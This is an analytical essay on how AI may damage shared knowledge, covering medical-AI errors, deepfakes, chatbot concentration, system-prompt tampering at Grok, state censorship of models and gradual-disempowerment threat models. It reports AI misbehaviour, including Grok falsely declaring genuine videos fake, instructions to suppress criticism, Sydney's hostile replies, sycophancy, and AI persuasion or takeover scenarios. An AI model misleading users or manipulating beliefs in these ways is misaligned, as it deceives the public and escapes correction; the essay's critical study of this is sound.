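*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) records workers' accounts of losing skill in planning and quality checks. One worker asks, "what happens when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think?" In the example, people who lose AI in the 11th period make good decisions 34% of the time, about half as often as before AI existed. But an outage is obvious, so people can postpone whatever isn't urgent, bring back retired staff and repair the system. An outage would probably have to last for months or coincide with another emergency to kill a million people. A war is the most plausible case, since an enemy might cut off AI services when hospitals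 and food suppliers needed them most.

People get no such warning of an undetected error. Sánchez describes an AI system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent study found that it performed poorly. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, it rated the first as the higher risk only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that AI may erode the expertise people need to catch such mistakes. This applies equally to people who supervise AI systems.

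A small error in AI advice can kill many people if it lasts long enough. Suppose doctors around the world follow AI advice for 500 million patients a year, and a flaw in it kills one extra patient in every 10,000, or 50,000 people a year. The harm would be serious but far below a catastrophe if researchers found the flaw after one year, whereas a million people would die if finding it took twenty years.

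An individual doctor would be unlikely to notice the flaw in the AI's advice. One who treats 2,000 patients a year would see one extra death every five years and have no reason to blame the AI. Statisticians could find the flaw by comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with similar patients whose doctors didn't, but not if every doctor follows it. A health service could preserve a comparison group by having some doctors work without AI, if their patients agree. Those doctors would also keep the skills needed to treat patients during an AI outage.

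## Fabricated media and the loss of trusted evidence

To check what an expert, a witness or a government tells them, people need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. For more than a century, photographs, film and sound recordings have provided much of it. AI can now fabricate all three cheaply. People may then believe fakes or reject genuine recordings. The second problem may be harder to fix, because every fake that journalists expose gives people another reason to doubt the next recording.

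### How recordings keep witnesses honest

Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's accounts. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep people honest when they give those accounts. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie, as happened with President Richard Nixon, who denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to obstruct the investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

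Rini thinks recordings matter even more because people who know they may have been recorded take more care to tell the truth. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. When Trump admitted there were none, many observers trusted Comey more, since he had given his account knowing tapes might exist. This effect disappears if a liar can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

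When software made photographs easy to alter, people could still ask for a video. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she isn't sure there is another form of evidence to fall back on after video. Her argument rests on examples, and she has no measurements to support her suspicion that people lie less about public events than they did before recordings were common.

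### How fakes weaken genuine video

The philosopher Don Fallis describes the damage as a loss of information. In an interview with Northeastern University, he explains that video lets people learn about events too distant in time or space to see for themselves, and that easily made fakes reduce how much they can learn from it. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), which disputes how serious the threat is, shows that his measure of information reduces to a likelihood ratio.

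Suppose a video of a minister taking a bribe would appear 90% of the time if he took one and 1% of the time if he didn't. If fakes raise the second figure to 30%, the ratio falls from 90 to 3:

0.90 / 0.01 = 90

0.90 / 0.30 = 3

Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the minister was corrupt should be 91% sure after seeing the video in the first case, but only 25% sure in the second. Even a genuine video becomes weaker evidence, though nothing about it has changed. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* compares fakes to harmless milk snakes, which copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes and so make the stripes a less reliable warning.

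Fakes also weaken corroboration. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the many cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. If each video were 90 times as likely to appear after a real grab as after a false accusation, two independent videos would raise the probability of a grab from 10% to 99.9%. If easier faking reduced that ratio to 3, they would raise it only to 50%, and to less than that if one person could have faked both.

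The 30% is hypothetical, and the true figure must vary widely by subject. People have far more reason to fake a video of a president's confession or an enemy's atrocity than one of a stranger's garden. Fakes therefore weaken video evidence most on the subjects where reliable evidence matters most.

### Believing fakes

People are bad at spotting fakes by eye. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. On average, people were right about 55% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. Training and other kinds of help raised this to about 65%. If someone is right 55% of the time with both real and fake videos, their judgment that a video is real multiplies the odds that it is real by only about 1.2.

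AI-generated voices are no easier to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people judged a real voice and its clone to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

These experiments probably overestimate how well people can spot today's fakes, because AI systems have improved since. But participants usually had to judge a clip by itself, while people outside an experiment can find out who posted it and whether anyone else has reported the event.

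Detection software can help, but it tends to fall behind. Rini cites the forensics expert Hany Farid, who warns that fakers can use a detector to train their own systems until the fakes get past it. Chatbots are even less reliable at identifying fakes, as Israel's prime minister discovered during the 2026 war with Iran.

Courts have shown they can catch a poor fake. In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing lawsuit because she found that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The witness in the video had a flat voice and kept repeating the same facial expressions. A judge can study a video at length, question the people who submitted it and punish them if they lied.

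News organisations have less time to check material during a war. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, several Indian outlets reported on a fabricated video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two jets. Fact-checkers exposed it, but it had already reached a large audience. Most fakes have much smaller consequences. *No es una foto filtrada de Netanyahu mostrando un plan de ataque* (Navarro Sorolla, 2026) debunked an AI-edited image of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pointing at a board that read "Spain". People had shared it as proof that he was planning a media attack on the country.

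### Rejecting genuine evidence

The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gets from calling genuine evidence fake. Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* credits the term to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real scandals involving four politicians, and some then saw a statement in which the politician made this false claim. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also saw the false claim. The tactic worked on people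 from both parties, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent.

The tactic mostly failed against video, except in one experiment in which the politician also blamed political opponents. These results suggest that people still trusted video much more than text, as we would expect from Rini's argument. But the results came out in 2024, before realistic AI video became widely available, so video's advantage may have shrunk since.

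The false claims also did not consistently make people less likely to believe that the scandal had happened. Some participants may have welcomed an excuse to keep supporting a politician they liked. That would be bad for accountability, but it would not mean they had lost the ability to tell what is true. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gains.

A fact-check was much less effective in March 2026, when people decided that genuine videos of Netanyahu were fake. On 12 March he spoke on video about the war with Iran. A blurry still from the video seemed to show six fingers on one hand, a common flaw in older AI images, and some people concluded that he was dead and Israel was hiding it. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact quickly showed that the extra finger was the edge of his palm. But on 13 March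 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the hand clearly had six fingers.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. NDTV's *Israeli PM Netanyahu's Coffee Video Under Scrutiny, Grok Calls It 'Deepfake'* (2026) reports that Grok told one user it was "100% sure" this video was fake as well. He posted another the next day. On 17 March he appeared in a video with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador. Grok called it satirical AI content in one reply and authentic footage in another, according to NDTV's *Netanyahu's 'I Am Alive' Video Confuses Grok. US Envoy Clarifies*. Huckabee then confirmed that the meeting was real. When Chowdhury wrote about the rumour on 20 March, eight days after it began, some people still didn't accept that Netanyahu was alive.

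Nobody has measured how many people believed the rumour, and there is no sign that it changed the course of the war. But it did appear in an official threat. Mint's *Netanyahu posts new video after Grok flags coffee shop clip as deepfake* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards vowed to kill Netanyahu "if he is still alive", though they may have been mocking him rather than expressing real doubt.

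Disbelief had more serious consequences in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view. When a video of him appeared months later, some opponents claimed that he was dead and the military had faked the video. Rini notes that the video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

### Signed records of where a file came from

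Many technology and media companies hope to restore trust with provenance records, which are signed statements about a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, which companies often market as Content Credentials. A camera that supports it calculates a short code from the image data, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the image no longer matches the code. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so viewers can see what changed.

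The technology is spreading from specialist cameras to ordinary phones. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photograph its camera app takes, and OpenAI and Google attach provenance records to images their AI systems generate. California rules scheduled for August 2026 require large AI companies to label their output in this way, and rules scheduled for 2027 require large platforms to show these records to users. But when journalists at The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real.

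A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was genuine. Someone can photograph a screen that shows a fake, stage an event with actors, or give a real picture a false caption. The signing can also fail, as it did in 2025 when a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it had not captured. Nikon had to cancel the certificates it had issued.

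A missing record proves even less, because taking a screenshot or uploading a file often removes the record. But missing records will become more suspicious as signing spreads. Suppose half of genuine videos have a valid record and only 1% of fakes do. If a video would otherwise have a likelihood ratio of 3, a valid record raises it to 150, and a missing one lowers it to about 1.5. If 95% of genuine videos have a record, a missing one lowers the ratio to about 0.15, so the video becomes evidence that the event did not happen. A villager who films a massacre on an old phone would then find it harder to convince anyone than if signing had never existed, and so might a dissident who removes the record to avoid being identified.

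### Whether people ever trusted the camera alone

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) objects that trust in recordings has always depended on social practices. A thermometer is reliable because people design it, maintain it and answer for its faults, and he thinks the same is true of photographs. Newspapers can easily alter digital pictures, but readers still trust news photographs because the profession punishes photographers who manipulate them.

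Faking is also as old as photography. In 1869 the New York World asked who could trust a photograph any more. After the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supposed crimes, which he made by pasting its members' heads onto actors' bodies. American newspapers routinely doctored pictures from the 1880s to the 1920s. The practice declined when journalists built their professional reputation on accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable but don't destroy its value as evidence.

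*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* adds that fakes can't completely drive out genuine recordings, because a fake works only if people generally trust the kind of recording it imitates. It also argues that genuine pictures are usually cheaper to make than convincing fakes. In 2022 a good deepfake still took a powerful computer, plenty of footage of the target and considerable skill. Habgood-Coote relied on similar difficulties a year later.

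That part of the objection is out of date, since anyone can now type a description and get a realistic video with sound within minutes. Rini argued in 2020 that speed and cost would set deepfakes apart from older forgeries. A faker can produce a second recording overnight to back up the first, or flood the internet with conflicting versions of an event. Flooding also weakens the claim that fakers need people's trust, because a government that has committed a massacre gains if nobody believes any footage of it.

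Professional norms can still keep recordings from known photographers and newspapers trustworthy, as Habgood-Coote expects. They do much less for anonymous footage, because nobody can punish a faker they can't identify. This gap is serious because the first pictures of a disaster or an attack often come from strangers. American newspapers also took decades to make faking disreputable, while people in an emergency may have only minutes to judge whether footage is real.

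### Warnings when there is no time to check

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* points out that people may do well to trust videos even if most are fake, as long as believing a fake does much less harm than rejecting a real one. If most fakes are funny cat videos, for example, believing them does little harm. The same reasoning supports obeying a doubtful order to evacuate a building. It doesn't give a leader an easy answer in a military crisis, because acting on a false warning could start a war and ignoring a true one could lose it.

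Suppose a president thinks there is a 1% chance that an enemy has just attacked a distant base, and then sees a video of the base burning. If such a video is 90 times as likely to appear when there has been an attack as when there hasn't, the probability of an attack rises to 48%. If it is only 3 times as likely, the probability rises to 3%. A president who hasn't realised how easy faking has become will treat a clip from social media as the stronger kind of evidence and may order a strike. But a president who has learned to distrust everything may treat footage from a secure military camera as the weaker kind and lose the chance to protect people.

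Armed forces can check for an attack using satellites, radar and secure telephone lines, so a fake video on social media is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself. A fake message to an official is harder to guard against. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The attempt failed. Officials can expose many other fakes by calling back on a known number, if they think of it and have time. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. It took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction, longer than an intercontinental missile typically needs to reach its target.

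In an epidemic, the greater danger is that the public won't believe a true warning. Ordinary people have no satellites or secure lines to check it with. They learn that hospitals are full from videos of crowded wards and official statements, both of which are easy to fake. Deaths can multiply while people argue about whether the videos are real.

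## A few AI companies as society's source of information

People who can't judge a video for themselves can ask a chatbot, as X users did when they wanted to know whether Netanyahu was alive. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, so a fault at one of them can mislead millions of people at once. An owner or a government can also steer the answers. And if people stop visiting the newspapers and websites that AI systems take their facts from, those sources may run out of money.

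### How concentrated use is

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Google said in July 2025 that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached two billion people a month.

AI chatbots are a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people in the same survey got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps. According to Press Gazette, chatbot use for news isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

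Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* gives a higher figure, partly because it covers a whole month. The British communications regulator found that 21% of adults had used AI for news and 13% had used ChatGPT, so one company served about three-fifths of these users. But adults came across about 12 news sources a month on average, whereas the imagined society relies on one.

AI models can differ from one another even if most people use the same one. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found clear differences between models from different regions, and also among American models. A second model could reveal the mistakes of the one everyone uses, but only if people consulted it. Consulting it wouldn't help if both models shared the same flaw, as rival models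 often do.

### Faults that reach everyone at once

Suppose 1,000 newspapers each have a 5% chance of getting a piece of medical advice wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 newspapers print bad advice and the other 950 can correct them. If everyone instead asks one AI system that is just as reliable, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that everybody does. The average number of people misled is the same, but if the AI system is wrong, no one is left to point out the mistake.

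The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest test of how AI handles news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists assessed 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as a link that didn't support the claim, and 20% had significant errors of fact or quotation.

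Gemini did much worse than the others overall, mainly because of its sources. But all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers, so users who switched from Gemini would have got better links but hardly any more accuracy. The assistants also struggled with the same kinds of question. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In an emergency, people need changing figures such as death tolls. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer.

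The journalists work for organisations that compete with AI for an audience, and they didn't mark human news summaries in the same way, so the test can't show whether AI is worse than an ordinary news site. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's part of the test, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% about six months earlier.

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. In a newer test, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive subjects. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists some of the mistakes. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime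 minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude both sometimes gave a rate of support for asylum seekers that was more than a year out of date.

AI can also be a better source of information than what people used before. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

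How soon anyone notices a fault depends on how obvious it is. OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o more flattering within days, because users could see the change. A fault that affected one question in 1,000 would be harder to notice. A test with 22 randomly chosen questions would have only a 2% chance of including an affected one, and repeating the same questions would not improve that chance. Testers would need about 3,000 different questions for a 95% chance. The company has far more conversations to examine, but to find the fault in them it has to suspect a problem and know the right answer. Users could still turn to doctors, newspapers and official websites, unless these had also taken their answers from the faulty system.

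### Owners who change the answers

Companies give a chatbot instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. An employee who edits the prompt can change millions of answers within minutes, without retraining the model.

This happened repeatedly in 2025 with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs. In February users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July Grok praised Hitler after an update that included instructions to be blunt and not to fear offending people. xAI said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

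Outsiders can't verify xAI's explanations, but if they are true, one employee could change what a major chatbot told the public. People noticed the changes in May and July within hours because they were crude and because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X. An instruction to leave out one kind of criticism in private chats could last much longer before anyone noticed. Publishing prompts helps only if they are complete, and it doesn't reveal whether a company has also steered the model through training.

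### Limits that governments impose

Chinese law requires AI companies to steer their models' answers. Under rules from 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, unlike users who get a false answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned,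 as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Most of these models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. Chinese models also learn from already censored text. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which is hard to explain by general differences in quality or data.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than the same requests about a foreign or invented country. They also refused more often to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Such refusals could hinder people trying to organise their own response to a disaster that officials deny.

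Users elsewhere face limits too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found refusals or omissions in models from China, Russia and Western countries, mostly on subjects that matter to each company's domestic audience. Some limits are meant to protect users from propaganda. Playtech.ro's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Meta AI consistently refused, citing the sanctions, while ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries and links and did not always warn the user. The researchers asked for these outlets by name, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive such material.

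Researchers abroad can detect the limits a state puts on models by comparing models, as these studies did. People in China have much less opportunity to do this because the government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. Omissions are also harder to count than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but found substantial evidence that it left out critical material or reframed it in the government's favour.

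### Sources that lose their income

An AI assistant that answers a question about the news usually relies on someone else's reporting. If the answer satisfies the reader, the newspaper that paid for the reporting gets no visit, so it can't show the reader an advertisement or sell them a subscription. According to the EBU and BBC, the Financial Times has said its traffic from search fell by 25–30%. A newspaper that gets 40% of its readers from search would lose a tenth of its readers if search traffic fell by 25%. AI summaries are probably not the only cause of such declines, and nobody has established how much of the decline they caused.

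It is also unclear how often people follow the links in AI answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news in the countries where the survey included this question, so more than four in ten of these users say they click through often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure, with only one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through. People may overstate how often they check, so the true figures could be lower.

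Publishers notice the loss in their accounts within months, but the public may not notice for years, because people don't know about the investigations that never took place. If a local newspaper closes, the doctor who suspects that a preservative is destroying livers has one fewer place to take her story, and if nobody else reports it, AI systems have nothing to summarise. Public broadcasters, universities and statistics offices would remain, since they don't depend on clicks, though a government that wanted less scrutiny could cut their budgets.

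### Epistemic capture

*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) uses "epistemic capture" for a state in which AI systems largely determine what becomes public knowledge and people lose the independence to correct them. Wihbey points out that AI systems learn from records of the past, while democracy often depends on things nobody has recorded, such as what a nurse knows from experience or what voters want but have never been asked about. If AI selects what the public hears, it may keep repeating old judgements.

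Wihbey applies this to journalism, content moderation and polling. Suppose an editor lets AI rank tips by how closely they resemble past front-page stories. A strange cluster of liver failures resembles none of them, so no reporter follows it up. A social network's AI moderator might then delete a doctor's warning that a preservative is causing the failures, because health authorities still said it was safe when the AI was trained. Polling could also fail if a pollster saves money by having AI predict people's answers from earlier surveys. If support for vaccination suddenly dropped from 80% to 50%, the AI might still predict 80%, and officials would order too many doses and do too little to persuade people.

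In each case AI removes a place where new information could have entered public debate, so society loses several ways of noticing the same error. The argument is theoretical and isn't evidence of how far editors, moderators or pollsters have handed these decisions to AI. The danger is much smaller if people keep collecting information directly, for example by interviewing 1,000 real voters whenever they use a simulated poll.

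### What is new compared with broadcasters and search engines

People relied heavily on a few sources of information long before AI. The BBC reaches 80% of British adults in a month, almost four times the number who use AI for news, and Google has dominated web search for two decades. Broadcasters have made serious mistakes, and many have been controlled by governments.

A broadcast is public, so rivals, regulators and anyone who knows better can hear the same words and object. A search engine's ranking can mislead people, but it traditionally offered a page of competing sources. An AI assistant usually gives one answer in private, and the next user may receive a different one. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees an AI assistant's refusal to answer. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds that AI errors are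 hard to trace because they often have no identifiable author and outsiders have little access to training data.

Outsiders can still ask the questions themselves, as Full Fact did. This works less well when answers depend on a user's location, history or wording, because a tester with a new account may never see what a regular user sees. Independent researchers would learn more from a random sample of real conversations with names and private details removed. Regulators could require the companies, which hold these records, to provide samples.

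### Competition, open models and users who switch

Competition is the best protection against an owner who steers answers. Musk can't edit the instructions of ChatGPT or Claude, and users who distrust Grok can leave it in seconds. But users have to notice the steering first, and a government can pressure every company in its territory.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another defence. A company can't secretly change a copy that is already on someone else's computer. But the copy keeps any limits that came from training. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the difference between requests about China and requests about other countries even among open-weight models, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the limits of DeepSeek's R1 model passed to smaller models trained on its answers. Skilled developers can remove some of these limits.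 In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that answers questions about subjects China censors. Most people don't run their own models, so this defence mainly helps journalists, researchers and companies that build services for others.

Competition helps less when several chatbots make the same mistake. Checking a second chatbot would probably have exposed DeepSeek's error about the prime minister, but a user who compared Gemini with Claude could have taken their shared, outdated figure for asylum support as confirmed. An official website or a person with direct knowledge is a better check than another chatbot.

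Switching to another assistant does least to help the sources that lose income, because a newspaper earns nothing from an unread article, whichever assistant summarised it. Licence fees from AI companies could replace some of the money. Publishers have also tried running their own chatbots. ChatEurope (2026), a project of European media organisations, answers questions only from its partners' articles and links to them. It received about 89,700 messages in its first 16 months, or roughly 5,600 a month, and the first month was the busiest. Many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles couldn't give them.

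## Direct cause of catastrophe or risk factor?

Damage to shared knowledge could kill a million people by itself, or it could leave a society less able to cope with an epidemic or a war. Writers on AI risk often make both claims at once, but the first needs much stronger evidence.

### The direct argument

The argument that AI's damage to knowledge could directly cause a catastrophe has three premises:

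1. AI makes society much worse at finding out what is true.
2. The damage resists repair.
3. The damage leads to mass death, or to the permanent loss of self-government, without a separate danger.

China's famine shows that an uncorrected mistake can kill millions of people without a plague or invasion. The argument still needs evidence that AI could cause such a mistake, and that society would fail to correct it before a million people died.

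The third premise mentions self-government because most writers who defend arguments like this one are concerned with existential catastrophe, which includes permanent dictatorship. A dictatorship might not kill a million people, but a government that nobody can correct may well do so eventually. If it had a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that deadly, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one within a century.

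### Disruptions that build up

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden takeover by an extremely capable system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower, "accumulative" route. In this scenario, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually make society more fragile, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made it hard to verify public records, or even messages from friends. Surveillance has made people afraid to speak openly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

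The weakest premise in this version is that damage to shared knowledge can cause a catastrophe without a separate danger. Kasirzadeh's definition includes a triggering event, and in her example the collapse starts with the cyberattack. AI could still be the direct cause, since the attackers use it, but the damage to shared knowledge only makes the blackout harder to survive.

Kasirzadeh also has to explain why society couldn't recover, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. Close connections also let less affected countries send help.

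Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of disruptions to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. But carbon dioxide accumulates because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody has shown that damage to shared knowledge lasts in a similar way. She proposes computer simulations and monitoring to detect when disruptions are approaching a dangerous threshold. Until researchers have done this work, her example shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is.

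### Harms that make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment; these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately; and the combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world at the start, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that AI systems don't pursue unlimited goals, so his argument doesn't begin with a rogue superintelligence.

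He gives the most detailed explanation of how each harm can weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens governments. Repeated emergencies can exhaust money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay for protection, so they have less reason to fix problems that hurt everyone else. Disinformation and rapid change can leave people ignorant, distrustful and unable to agree on what is wrong.

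Bales then describes three ways in which this could end in existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme power, people could hand over most decisions to AI systems that nobody can steer, or AI systems could seize control. In each case, poor shared knowledge makes it harder to notice the problem or organise against it, but doesn't drive the process. The weakest premise is again that the loss of knowledge leads to disaster without a separate danger, and Bales admits that all three routes are speculative.

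Bales also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. For example, he notes that a dramatic AI accident might frighten governments into careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. This makes sense in a paper about how things could go wrong, but it means readers can't use the paper to judge how probable the catastrophe is. In a footnote, Bales raises the possibility that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. AI's damage would then be a risk factor, and this argument requires far fewer assumptions.

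### Ideas that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't neglect all of them for long. If AI does this work instead, governments have less reason to care what happens to the public.

Their account of culture comes closest to a direct argument about shared knowledge. Harmful ideas can spread very well, but until now they have needed people to spread them. If an idea ruins most of its believers, eventually too few are left to spread it, or their society loses out to others. This limits how much harm an idea can do. If AI systems come to write, select and read most of what circulates, an idea could survive without human believers, and that limit would disappear. AI could also speed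 up the discovery of ideas that exploit human weaknesses, which would give people less time to learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern that AI systems reproduce easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave emotional, defensive or hostile replies. Users and journalists published these conversations, which ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and the pattern still depended on humans, who did much of the spreading.

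The possible outcomes also vary greatly in severity. In a milder one, human culture flourishes but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable work but are marginal within modern states. In the worst one, ideologies hostile to people spread among AI systems and do more harm than any human ideology could.

The weakest premise is that such an ideology could kill people just by spreading. AI systems would also need control over food, money or weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to gain this control as AI replaces people in the economy and the state. They argue that a loss of human influence in one area leads to losses in the others. But people would then die because they had lost control of the economy and the state. The damage to culture would help explain why nobody had stopped this.

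The old limit on harmful ideas, their dependence on people, was also never strict enough to prevent a catastrophe as defined here. Mao's belief in a grain surplus contributed to millions of deaths, and his party remained in power. Removing the limit would therefore matter most for the risk of human extinction.

### Persuasion and lock-in

Persuasive AI could also make a set of beliefs very hard to change. In her essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes notes that people pass on their beliefs imperfectly. Children reject their parents' religion, and party members lose interest. AI tutors, companions and assistants could prevent much of this by reinforcing the approved beliefs every day. An ideology that gains no converts and keeps 80% of its followers in each generation would have 33% of its original number after five generations. If AI raised retention to 99%, it would still have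 95%.

Ideologies that encouraged their followers to use such tools would therefore grow at the expense of others. Parents would also worry that a rival group's AI might manipulate their children, so they would allow only AI that shared the family's views. Barnes thinks this could end in isolated groups that can't cooperate, or in an authoritarian state that never loses control. In her most pessimistic scenario, power determines what people believe, and governments make increasingly serious mistakes. She compares these to Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that Stalin's government imposed on Soviet biologists. Such mistakes could directly cause mass death, since a government might ruin its country's harvests because nobody could correct it.

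Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have had fewer descendants, so people probably have few weaknesses that a stranger can exploit in a short conversation. Friends and partners have much more influence, but only because they spend so much time together. AI companions could spend that much time with millions of people at once.

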